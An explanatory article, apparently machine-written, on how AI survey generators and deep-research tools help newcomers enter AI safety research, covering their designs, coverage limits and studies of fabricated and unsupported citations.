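# AI-generated literature reviews and deep-research tools as a way into AI safety research

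## What are these tools, and what does a newcomer to AI safety need from them?

An AI-generated literature review is an overview, with citations, of published research on a topic. An AI system writes it after searching for relevant works and reading some or all of them. This can take minutes, while a human author would need weeks or months. The speed appeals to people new to a subject, including those entering AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

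Suppose a neuroscientist wants to move into interpretability, the part of AI safety that studies what goes on inside a neural network. She can analyse brain recordings but doesn't know what a sparse autoencoder is, which papers everyone in the subfield has read, or what researchers disagree about. She asks a deep-research tool for a literature review, and ten minutes later she has a report with a few dozen links.

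A survey article, the academic form of such a review, would teach her terms such as "probe" (a small classifier that reads information off a network's internal activity) and "sparse autoencoder" (a tool that splits that activity into many separate features). It would map the subfield, point out the key works and explain the disputes, such as whether researchers should try to reverse-engineer networks completely or settle for simpler tools that help with a particular safety problem. It would also list open problems she could work on. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a good survey compares approaches and traces how ideas evolved. The *Literature Reviews* page on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, recommends literature reviews for fields whose textbooks are missing, too broad or too dated.

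Surveys go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues counted new papers in four computer science categories of arXiv, the free server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. The weekly average rose from 580 in the first seven months of 2023 to 1,377 in the same months of 2026. In AI safety, a group of volunteers and researchers has tried to keep up by publishing a yearly overview. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, organizes about 800 links, partly to help new researchers orient themselves and learn the standing criticisms of each line of work. The group spent about two hours on each entry, and its members say they are specialists in almost none of the work covered.

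### Four kinds of tool

A survey generator writes an academic survey article from a large set of papers. AutoSurvey (2024) was an early one, followed by SurveyX and SurveyForge in 2025 and DeepSurvey and SurveyWeave in 2026. Most come from research papers rather than companies, so they are harder for a newcomer to use than a chatbot. For example, Zhang and colleagues had not yet released SurveyWeave's code when they described it in November 2026. They argue that writing a survey differs from ordinary web research in scale and precision, because a survey draws on hundreds or thousands of papers and has to leave out neighbouring topics that use the same words. A survey of interpretability for AI safety, for instance, has to decide how much to take from the older literature on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect.

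Many survey generators fall well short of that scale. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, compared the length of their reference lists with that of the lists in human-written surveys. AutoSurvey's lists were almost as long as the human ones, but those of six other generators were between 3% and 24% as long. Google's Deep Research, a general-purpose tool, reached 33%.

Deep-research tools are AI agents that search repeatedly, read what they find and write a cited report on almost any question. The best-known general ones are deep research in ChatGPT, Deep Research in Google's Gemini, Research in Anthropic's Claude and the Research mode of Perplexity, an AI search company. In October 2026, TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared all four on one question about home heating. The reports took four to seven minutes and cited 7 to 50 sources.

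These tools start from the open web. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the tool searches the public web and any uploaded files by default, and it proposes a research plan that the user can change before the search begins. The user can also restrict the search to named websites, or have the tool favour those sites while it searches the rest of the web. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar plan, with Google Search as the default source. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* explains that Claude runs a series of searches, each building on the last, and that only paying users have access. OpenAI's tutorial *Deep research* (2025) recommends the feature for "trying to get oriented in an unfamiliar space", which is the neuroscientist's situation.

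Other assistants search only scholarly databases. The index, or database of works that a tool can search, matters more than the brand. *AI Tools for Literature Search* (Lahrsow and Baumgarten, 2024), a guide that Tübingen University Library last revised in May 2026, lists fifteen such assistants, including Elicit, Consensus, Undermind, Asta and Google Scholar Labs. Many share an index. Shiri (2026), in *Beyond search*, notes that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all use Semantic Scholar, the research institute Ai2's database of more than 200 million publications. Elicit and Consensus also use OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and PubMed, which covers medicine. A newcomer who asks a second assistant to check the first may therefore be searching much the same collection twice. Asta also comes from Ai2, and Lahrsow and Baumgarten report that its full texts come mainly from arXiv,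 which suits machine learning better than law or history.

Several of these assistants now search in repeated rounds, much as the general tools do, so the main remaining difference is where they search. LMU's *AI-Generated Tools for Academic Research*, a university library guide, describes their reports as "orientation artifacts", with timelines, foundational papers and research gaps. The guide presents them as a way for a researcher to understand a new field quickly, not as finished reviews to paste into a paper.

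An AI-built database or wiki is a collection that its owner keeps and can search repeatedly. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built by a former quantitative trader who was learning interpretability from scratch and could not find a good way to search for papers by technique or dataset. Claude first gathered about 350 papers as a seed set, the starting point for a search that follows citations. The trader then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the 350, and Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. A wiki works in the same way but has linked pages instead of records. A journalist at Platformer, a technology newsletter, built a personal wiki with a language model and found it the year's most useful aid to desk work, though it needs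 a fair amount of maintenance.

### Where AI safety research appears

Conference papers are the most visible part of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. NeurIPS 2026 was not included because it had not yet taken place. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model classified 2,328 as AI safety. Their number grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, or from 0.3% to 8.3% of accepted papers. Only about 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, and most of the growth came from researchers without such links.

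Subfields differ greatly in how much of their work reaches these conferences. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the papers. AI control, which looks for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, accounts for 9. Work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior, accounts for 5. The exact numbers depend on how the classifier separated the subfields, since it assigned each paper to only one. Still, a newcomer to control who read only conference proceedings would find very few papers on it.

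The rest is spread over several places. Many papers appear on arXiv without going through a conference. Laboratories also publish on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, posts long interactive articles and short monthly updates on its site, Transformer Circuits. Distill, an online journal, published early interpretability work in a similar format. Researchers also post arguments, negative results and research programmes on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work. Some of the most useful criticism of this forum and lab-site work is in the comments underneath.

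No single index holds all of this, because each restricts what it includes. Elicit covers over 138 million papers, including arXiv preprints, but excludes books, dissertations and non-academic publications, so it leaves out even influential LessWrong posts. Collections built by hand had similar restrictions. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier list of research on the safety of transformative AI, attempted full coverage only for work that safety organisations intended for traditional review, about 360 items from 2016 onwards. The *Shallow review* had to combine arXiv, the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. A general web search can in principle reach all these places, but it returns a ranked selection of pages for each query and doesn't list what it left out.

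Even when an index includes a work, its record may be misleading. In the discussion under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former member of the Transformer Circuits team said that the arXiv copies of two of the team's papers had almost no citations and lacked many results that were in the web versions. A tool that ranks papers by citation count could easily miss these copies.

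### What can go wrong in a review

The simplest fault is a fabricated citation, a reference to a work or web address that does not exist. For example, a reader of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found an entry listing a critique that apparently nobody had written, with an obvious placeholder link. An unsupported citation is harder to spot, because the work is real but does not support the review's claim. A review might cite a paper on lie detectors as proof that they work on commercial chatbots, when the paper's experiments used only a small model trained to lie.

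Coverage is the share of the relevant works that a review finds. In a comment on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work reported that an automatically categorised list behind the study missed about half of that work. A review with low coverage may also be skewed by popularity bias, the tendency to cite already highly cited works more than an informed human author would. For example, a review of interpretability might repeatedly cite a few famous papers on sparse autoencoders and omit a little-known paper that found a flaw in the method. According to Shiri, Consensus uses citation counts as one of its signals for ranking studies. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and are a poor guide to its importance.

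The little-known paper in that example would contain a contrasting citation, one that disagrees with the cited work. These citations are valuable to a newcomer because they show where the disputes are.

The last two terms concern the map. A framing is a way of naming and dividing a problem that determines what counts as relevant to it. Interpretability has at least two in current use. In one, researchers reverse engineer a model by breaking it into its working parts and describing what each part computes. In the other, described on Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* page, they start from a safety problem, such as detecting hidden goals, and apply whatever lightweight tools help, without waiting for a full account of the mechanism. A probe that catches lies for unknown reasons is unfinished work under the first framing but may be a success under the second.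 The same review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* page describes its own division of the subject as not very clean and directs readers to other framings. An AI-written review may not include such a warning.

Framing lock-in means settling early on one framing, which then steers what a person or field searches for, reads and works on. If the neuroscientist's first review presents interpretability only as reverse engineering, she may search for papers on circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) and then choose a project on circuits without considering the pragmatic approach.

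These faults are largely independent, so a review can avoid one and still have another. Suppose a review covers only 50 of a subfield's 100 relevant works, but every work it cites is real and correctly described. If the missing 50 are all forum posts, the reader also misses one side of any arguments that took place there, and checking every link in the review would not reveal the omission.

Benchmark designers grade these qualities separately. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity, uses about 39 criteria per task. Roughly half assess factual accuracy, 22% breadth and depth of analysis, 14% presentation and 12% citation of primary sources. Perplexity's own tool came first with 70.5%, but a newcomer cannot tell from that total whether the tool lost points for wrong facts or missing topics.

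The two AI safety collections above failed in opposite ways. The trader's database grew by following citation records, which leaves little room for invented papers, but at first it contained nothing from Distill. The *Shallow review* searched far more widely, including on forums, but listed a critique that did not exist. Checks for missing and invented papers can both miss a faulty framing, because coverage is measured against works already judged relevant. If those works are all about reverse engineering, a review can still score 100% while leaving out all research on lie detectors.

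## How does a tool turn a question into a cited review?

To write a review, a tool has to find works, plan an outline, write the text and attach citations. Early survey generators did each step once, in a fixed order. Newer ones can go back and correct earlier steps. Deep-research tools alternate between searching and reading until they have enough for a report. Each design makes some faults less likely and others more likely.

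### AutoSurvey, an early fixed pipeline

*AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first survey generators. It indexed 530,000 computer science papers from arXiv and stored an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the title and abstract. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. Given a topic, AutoSurvey retrieved the 1,200 papers whose embeddings were closest to the topic's.

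The language model could not take in that many abstracts at once, so AutoSurvey split them at random into batches. The model drafted an outline from each batch, then merged the drafts into one outline with eight sections. For each subsection, a new search found 60 papers, and the model wrote from at most the first 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. It could write many subsections in parallel. The model then checked the citations and smoothed the transitions. AutoSurvey ran the whole process twice and kept the better survey. A survey took about three minutes and cost little more than a dollar.

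The model marked each citation by writing a paper's title in square brackets, and the software then replaced it with the closest title in the index. This guaranteed that every reference existed, even when the model had written a title from memory, but not that it was the work the model had named. For example, if the model wrote the title of a LessWrong post about deceptive models, the software would link the sentence to whichever arXiv paper had the most similar title, because the index had no forum posts. The citation would then not support the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues reran AutoSurvey in 2026, they found that this step had also treated mathematical notation in brackets as paper titles.

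Wang and colleagues examined 100 claims that the cited papers did not support. In 51 of them, the model stretched a finding beyond what the paper showed. In 39, the citation did not fit the claim. For example, one sentence about the GDPR, the European data protection law, cited a paper that only mentioned the law. In the other 10, the model misread the paper. Wang and colleagues took the large share of stretched findings as a sign that the model still relied heavily on what it had learned in training.

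### What SurveyForge and SurveyX added

In *SurveyForge*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) worked on the outline and the choice of papers. They stored about 600,000 research papers and the outlines of about 20,000 review articles, and gave the model outlines from related surveys as examples. Language models rated the resulting outlines 86.7 out of 100, compared with 84.6 when the examples came from random surveys and 81.8 with no examples. The likely drawback is that the new survey divides its subject much as the older surveys did.

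SurveyForge also used citation counts to choose papers for each subsection. It grouped the search results into two-year periods and kept the most cited papers from each, in proportion to the number found in that period. For example, if 20 of 100 results came from one period and the subsection had room for 60 papers, it kept the 12 most cited from that period. This stops old papers from crowding out new ones, but it still favors a famous paper over a little-cited critique from the same period.

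Yan and colleagues measured the share of each tool's references that also appeared in a set of human-written surveys. It was about 40% for SurveyForge and 23% for AutoSurvey, compared with 63% for good human surveys. They call this "reference coverage", but their formula divides by the length of the generated survey's own reference list, so it doesn't measure the share of relevant works found. Ranking by citations raised the figure from 30% to 40%, more than any other change they tested. Part of that gain probably comes from the comparison itself, since human surveys also favour well-known papers.

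*SurveyX* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) widened the search by using 2.6 million arXiv papers and adding results from Google Scholar. It searched for a keyword, grouped the papers it found, drew new keywords from the groups and added the most suitable one to the search. It repeated this until it had 1,000 papers, then removed those that were off topic. It filled in a template of notes for each remaining paper, and the model wrote from these notes instead of the full texts.

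The model drafted the main sections of the outline from its training, because Liang and colleagues found in early tests that this was good enough. It used the collected papers only for the subsections. The main topics a newcomer sees would therefore reflect the model's training more than the search.

SurveyX added many of its citations after drafting. For each paragraph, it looked up relevant notes, removed poor citations and added better ones. The cited papers supported 85% of the claims with this step and 55% without it. But the step looks for papers that fit a paragraph the model has already written, so it may be less likely to add one that contradicts it.

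### How SurveyWeave finds its papers

In a fixed pipeline, a mistake in the search or the outline carries through to the finished survey. Zhang and colleagues designed SurveyWeave so that later steps can correct earlier ones. One AI agent manages the papers, another the outline and a third the survey text. The index used in their tests held 294,043 papers, mostly from four arXiv categories and all from 2023 or later.

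Suppose the neuroscientist asks for a survey of interpretability. A language model first writes three or four descriptions of the topic and four to eight keyword queries. Each description retrieves the 1,500 papers with the closest embeddings, while the keyword queries match exact phrases in titles and abstracts. SurveyWeave merges the results into one list, with papers that rank high in several searches near the top.

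A topic can have tens of thousands of candidate papers, and judging them all with a language model would take too much compute. SurveyWeave has the model label only about 500 papers as relevant or not, then uses the labels to train a ranker, a simple statistical model that can score the rest with very little compute. Of the 500, 200 come from the top of the merged list, 200 are chosen at random from the search results, and 100 are the papers outside the results that a first version of the ranker scored highest. This last group can include relevant papers that the queries missed.

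The language model then judges the papers in batches of 100, generally starting with the highest scores. It counts a paper as core if the paper directly contributes to the topic, and it must point to sentences in the abstract that show this. It stops after two batches in a row with fewer than 4% core papers. As a check, it also judges a random sample of up to 100 of the remaining papers. On the test topics, it judged 5,392 papers on average and kept 1,187 as core.

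The stopping rule saves a lot of work, but it depends on the ranker. A relevant paper that uses another field's vocabulary may rank so low that it never reaches the language model, and a random check of 100 papers is unlikely to include it.

### The rule for background papers

A survey also needs background papers, such as the one that introduced the type of neural network that most interpretability researchers now study. SurveyWeave finds them in the reference lists of the core papers. The maximum number it can add is

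B = ⌈16 × √C⌉,

where C is the number of core papers and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 core papers, √400 is 20, and 16 × 20 allows 320 background papers. With 1,600 core papers the limit is 640, so four times as many core papers only double the allowance. Zhang and colleagues chose a square root because they expected a fairly small body of influential work to supply the necessary context.

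SurveyWeave ranks the candidates by how many core papers cite them and breaks ties by total citations. Works that only one core paper cites can fill any remaining places.

Suppose an Alignment Forum post makes the best-known objection to sparse autoencoders, but no core paper cites it. The post can't become a candidate through the core papers' reference lists, and the initial search can't find it because that search covers only SurveyWeave's index, which doesn't include the post. A high total citation count would not help, because the count only breaks ties between works that core papers already cite. Even if several core papers did cite the post, those citations would count only if the separate citation database that SurveyWeave uses had a record of it. SurveyWeave does try to recover up to 250 of the most cited references missing from its index, which helps with famous papers from before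 2023 but much less with a forum post that few papers cite.

### From outline to finished survey

While judging the core papers, the language model also gives each one up to three concept tags, such as "probing" or "sparse autoencoders". SurveyWeave clusters similar tags into at most 200 groups and records how many core papers each group covers. It then writes two reports on the topic's main ideas and disputed boundaries, one based on Web sources and one based on earlier surveys.

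From this material, the outline agent drafts three outlines that each divide the field differently. For an interpretability survey, they might divide it by method, by generation of techniques, or by the safety problem each technique addresses. Another agent compares what each outline makes clear and what it obscures. The outline agent then chooses one way of dividing the field and borrows useful parts from the other outlines.

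SurveyWeave chooses a framing at this step, and comparing three framings is safer than accepting the first. However, all three start from the same core papers, and concepts with many papers carry more weight. The forum post could still influence the headings through the report from the web, but the survey could not cite it because the software that produces the final PDF rejects citations to works outside the collected set.

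The paper agent next chooses 3 to 10 papers for each section from a ranked list of 30. It ranks older papers by citations and recent ones by a quality score from the language model. If too few papers fit, it looks further down the list. If that fails, the outline agent narrows, merges, shortens or drops the section. A small subfield that publishes mainly on forums could lose its section this way, even if specialists consider it important.

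The survey agent writes a short trial draft to expose overlaps. Separate agents then write the sections in order, each able to read the earlier ones, and the introduction and conclusion come last. The finished surveys cited 157 papers on average, about a tenth of the core and background papers.

Finally, the agents review the survey for up to three rounds. The paper agent compares claims with the full text of the cited papers, while the outline agent looks for overlaps and for sections that have drifted from their purpose. They can ask for new text, more papers or a different outline. When Zhang and colleagues removed all exchanges between the agents, the score for evidence fell from 97.8 to 91.0 out of 100. But the overall score fell further when they cut off only the outline agent or only the paper agent than when they cut off all three, so more exchange did not always help.

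### How SurveyWeave scored

Zhang and colleagues compared SurveyWeave with other systems on 36 topics in computer science and in machine learning for science. Most came from a benchmark that *Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced. None covered AI safety as a whole, and the closest was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Zhang and colleagues also left out topics if their index had little material on them, so the scores do not apply to subfields that publish mainly on forums.

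All six systems in the table used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, searched the open web for its sources. TargetedRAG is a deliberately simple method that gives the model one prompt with the titles and abstracts of 300 papers that SurveyWeave had collected. SurveyAgent-HKA is another 2026 survey generator. Scores are out of 100.

| System | Overall | Overall, ignoring figures and tables | Evidence | Cost per survey | Minutes |
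|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 87.5 | 87.8 | 97.7 | $27.82 | 113 |
| SurveyForge | 81.3 | 84.6 | 91.7 | $7.60 | 13 |
| TargetedRAG | 81.1 | 83.5 | 95.1 | $0.40 | 12 |
| Codex | 79.9 | 80.6 | 83.1 | $1.05 | 26 |
| AutoSurvey | 77.8 | 81.1 | 92.5 | $4.39 | 16 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | 74.4 | 77.5 | 98.3 | $7.72 | 79 |

SurveyWeave came first, but about half of its lead over SurveyForge disappears when figures and tables don't count, because SurveyForge produces only text. TargetedRAG came within seven points for 40 cents, not counting the cost of collecting the papers. A strong model with a few hundred well-chosen abstracts can therefore produce a survey that scores nearly as well. Codex did worst on evidence, with adequate citations for only 64% of the statements that needed one, compared with 97% for SurveyWeave.

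The main judge was the same model that wrote the surveys. A different model judged a second evaluation, designed by Xu and colleagues. SurveyWeave still came first, but narrowly, scoring 4.58 out of 5 against 4.51 for both Codex and TargetedRAG. It won 15 of the 36 topics and TargetedRAG won 14, with the other seven tied.

SurveyWeave's coverage score of 92.5 also needs careful interpretation. It measures how well a survey explains ideas on a checklist drawn from earlier human-written surveys. The evaluation doesn't count the relevant papers that a survey missed. An objection that appears only in a forum post would probably not be on the checklist, so omitting it wouldn't lower the score.

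### The open loop of a deep-research tool

SurveyWeave writes its search queries before it has read anything on the topic, whereas a deep-research tool writes most of its queries during the search. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a cycle in which the agent writes queries, reads the results, identifies gaps and searches again. *Introducing deep research* reports that OpenAI trained its model on difficult browsing tasks, which taught it to plan a search in several steps, backtrack and react to what it finds.

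*CORE* (2026) sets out one version of this loop. The user's question stays the same throughout, but each new query depends on both the question and the evidence so far. At each turn the agent can search again, read more of the text around a passage it has found, or give its answer. *AgentIR* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula:

τₜ, aₜ ∼ π(· | Hₜ₋₁)

Here π is the language model, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of its reasoning, searches and results before turn t. The model uses that history to produce reasoning, τₜ, and an action, aₜ, which is either another search or the final answer.

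The search engine usually receives only the query, not this history. *AgentIR* identifies this as a weakness, because a short query can be ambiguous. For instance, if the neuroscientist's agent searches for "probe accuracy", it may get papers about electrodes in the brain instead of classifiers for neural networks.

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which a lead agent makes a plan and gives separate questions to sub-agents, which search on their own and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to continue. At the end, a review agent makes sure that every claim has a source. As in SurveyX, some of the citation work happens after most of the reading is done.

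The open loop can reach the forum post that SurveyWeave would miss. Even if no paper cites the post, the agent can read it when an early result links to it or a web search returns it, and then search for replies. But because each query builds on earlier results, the report depends on where the search began. If the first good result presents interpretability as reverse engineering, the next queries may all be about circuits, whereas a critique of reverse engineering may lead to queries about lie detectors and other practical tools.

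Some systems try to limit this drift. In *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026), a planning agent rereads the plan after each search and changes it if necessary. But it bases those changes on what the system has already found, so a one-sided start can also influence the new plan.

The agent also decides when it has enough evidence. SurveyWeave stops when new batches contain almost no relevant papers, a rough sign that little remains to be found in its index. A deep-research report may not include such a sign. ChatGPT users can get some idea of how thorough the search was from the activity history provided with each report, which shows how the research progressed.

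### Where each fault can enter

| Step | Fault it can introduce | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the index | Low coverage | An index of arXiv papers leaves out most forum and lab-site work. |
| Writing the first queries | Low coverage | The queries use one group's vocabulary and miss papers that describe the same idea in other words. |
| Ranking and judging | Low coverage | The language model stops before it reaches a relevant paper with an unusual abstract. |
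| Adding background papers | Popularity bias | Works that many core papers cite come first, and a post that none of them cites is never a candidate. |
| Planning the outline | Framing lock-in | The review adopts one division of the field, perhaps from older surveys or from the model's training. |
| Assigning papers to sections | Popularity bias; loss of contrasting citations | A famous paper takes the place of a little-cited critique. |
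| Writing the text | Unsupported citation | The model stretches a finding beyond what the paper showed. |
| Attaching citations | Fabricated or unsupported citation | The model writes a reference from memory, or the software matches it to the wrong paper. |
| Reviewing the draft | Low coverage that nobody notices | The reviewers mostly compare the text with papers the system has already collected. |
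| Choosing the next query in a deep-research tool | Framing lock-in | Early results supply the terms for later searches. |

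## Are the cited works real, and do they support the claims?

Suppose the neuroscientist's review includes the sentence "Sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests better than probes do", followed by a link. To check the citation, she first opens the link to see whether the work exists, then reads the abstract to see whether it is about sparse autoencoders. She then looks for the comparison with probes, because the work might report the opposite result or never compare the two methods.

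In tests published in 2026, AI research agents usually passed the first two checks and often failed the third. None of these tests treated AI safety as a separate field, but the faults come from how the tools search and write, so they probably occur there too. Most tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### Does the work exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected more than 220,000 links from AI-written answers and reports for *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Some came from two deep-research tools and eight chatbots with web search, which had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Most, 168,021, came from a second test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 used web search to answer 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields.

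Real web pages often disappear, so a dead link doesn't prove that a model made up the address. Rao and colleagues therefore used software that requested each address and, if the site returned an error or didn't respond, looked the address up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't. They didn't count "access forbidden" errors as failures, because many academic publishers block automated visitors. When they opened a sample of the pages that gave this error in a real browser, 99.7% were on working sites.

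The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as hallucinated if the page later went offline. This could happen to a little-read AI safety blog that has shut down, for instance. Rao and colleagues still describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out blocked and ambiguous links, but it is doubtful that the rates are lower bounds for obscure pages.

The table shows the results for the ten systems. The failed links are the hallucinated and stale ones together.

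| System | Links | Failed | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
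| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

These counts add up to 23,269 links, but the paper gives a total of 53,090 for this test. The rest may come from the 13 other systems in the dataset, which Rao and colleagues left out of the comparison for reasons such as missing text.

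Together, the deep-research tools hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the chatbots. But this difference comes from Gemini's tool, which cited about 113 links per question and supplied almost three quarters of all the deep-research links. OpenAI's tool had a lower hallucination rate than six of the eight chatbots.

Rao and colleagues suggest that a tool that combines many pages over many steps may blend parts of real web addresses into new ones. OpenAI's tool may avoid this by linking only to pages it has opened. They couldn't test either idea without access to the tools' inner workings.

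A search engine's records include some pages that have since disappeared, so a tool that copies addresses from search results should produce a few stale links. The four GPT chatbots produced none, which suggests that the models generated the failed addresses from memory. This evidence is weak because each chatbot had only about 18 to 35 failed links.

Citing more sources did not make the individual links more reliable. In the test with expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per answer, of which 8.5% failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11, of which 4.2% failed.

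The failure rates by field, which come from this second test and count stale links as failures, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Engineering and technology, probably the closest field to AI safety, was at 6.1%. The choice of chatbot sometimes mattered more than the field. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude's links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini's.

Much of this problem can be fixed. When Rao and colleagues gave the same three chatbots a link-checking tool, the share of failed links fell below 1%. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, did worse because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

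Academic references are harder for a language model to get right on its own. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models, not the research tools built around them. The five newest models, all from 2026, got every bibliographic detail right in only 31.8% of their responses and made up the reference in 35.3%.

### What a scholarly index fixes

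Tools that search a scholarly database can prevent most fabricated citations by design. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes one method. The tool gives each retrieved paper a label, and the language model uses these labels as citations. Ordinary software then compares the labels in the draft with the list of retrieved papers. If a label has no match, the model must rewrite the answer. If all the labels match, the software adds the references and links.

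The software runs the same check every time, even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. The check is also safer than AutoSurvey's title matching, which could match a citation to the wrong paper.

Tay ran 100 references, half from Consensus and half from Undermind, through a reference checker. It matched 93, 14 of which had small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven. All seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or an altered title. The test was small and informal, but its result agrees with a 2024 study and a master's thesis on similar tools.

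*Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026), published in Nature, describes OpenScholar, an open-source system from Ai2 that also answers questions from retrieved papers. It finds relevant passages in 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. Its developers also created ScholarQABench, a benchmark with 2,967 expert-written questions. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) contrasts OpenScholar with general-purpose AI systems, which often cite irrelevant work or invent sources.

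According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar substantially reduced hallucinated citations, and its answers were more helpful than those of expert annotators about 50% to 70% of the time. Helpfulness is a broader measure than citation support, so the helpfulness result doesn't mean that the cited papers supported every sentence. The developers say that such systems can't fully automate literature reviews.

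This protection depends on the quality of the index. Tay warns that if databases such as Semantic Scholar take in fake papers or references, the tools that rely on them may cite the fakes as real. Even when a paper is real, the software can confirm that the model retrieved it, but not that the model described it correctly.

### Is the work on the topic?

A cited work may be real but have little to do with the subject of the review. *BizSage* (2026) compared several AI research agents on writing literature surveys and checked the references in 20 outputs from each. One of them, InternAgent-1.5, gave only five references that didn't exist, but about 40% of its real references came from unrelated fields. A tool that only looks for fabricated references would accept these off-topic ones. Ambiguous search queries may be one reason the agent included them.

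Most models do better than that. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied all three tests to 14 language models, 11 proprietary and three open. At least 94% of the links from each proprietary model worked, and 81% to 96%, depending on the model, led to a page on the right topic.

### Does the work support the sentence?

The same models did much worse at citing sources that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues gave each model web search and had it write cited reports on 130 research questions. They ran the models in their own set-up, so the results don't describe the finished deep-research products in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

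Software split each report into sentences, paired the sentences with their links and downloaded the linked pages. A language model then judged whether each page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence, didn't contain the fact or left the matter unclear. The paper calls the result factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited pages support the sentences, so a true sentence with the wrong source would fail.

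The proprietary models scored between 39% and 77%. This table shows seven of them.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
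| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% were on topic, but fewer than half supported the sentence they were cited for. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Claude Opus 4.5, so newer versions were not always better. DeepTRACE, another audit of AI research tools, found a similar overall range of citation accuracy, 40–80%. The three open models scored 24% to 51%, and more than half of their attempts produced no usable cited report.

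Citations supported the models' claims less often when the models searched for longer. Onweller and colleagues tested two of the models at seven limits, from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as web searches. For GPT-5.4, the share of supported citations fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. At every limit, at least 92% of links still worked and were on topic. A newcomer who asks for a more thorough search may therefore get more sources but less reliable claims.

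Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep apart, so they mixed up facts from different pages or cited the wrong page. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a report based on two searches may make simpler claims, which are easier to support. The paper also doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, so some of the sharper drops, such as GPT-5.4's fall from 37% to 17% between 100 and 150 calls, could be partly due to chance.

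The scores also depend on the model that acted as judge. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. Two features of the method may have made the scores too low:

- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. The citation may have been meant only for the last sentence.
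- For the topic test, the judge saw no more than 5,000 characters of each page. The paper doesn't say whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, a result near the end of a long paper would have counted as missing.

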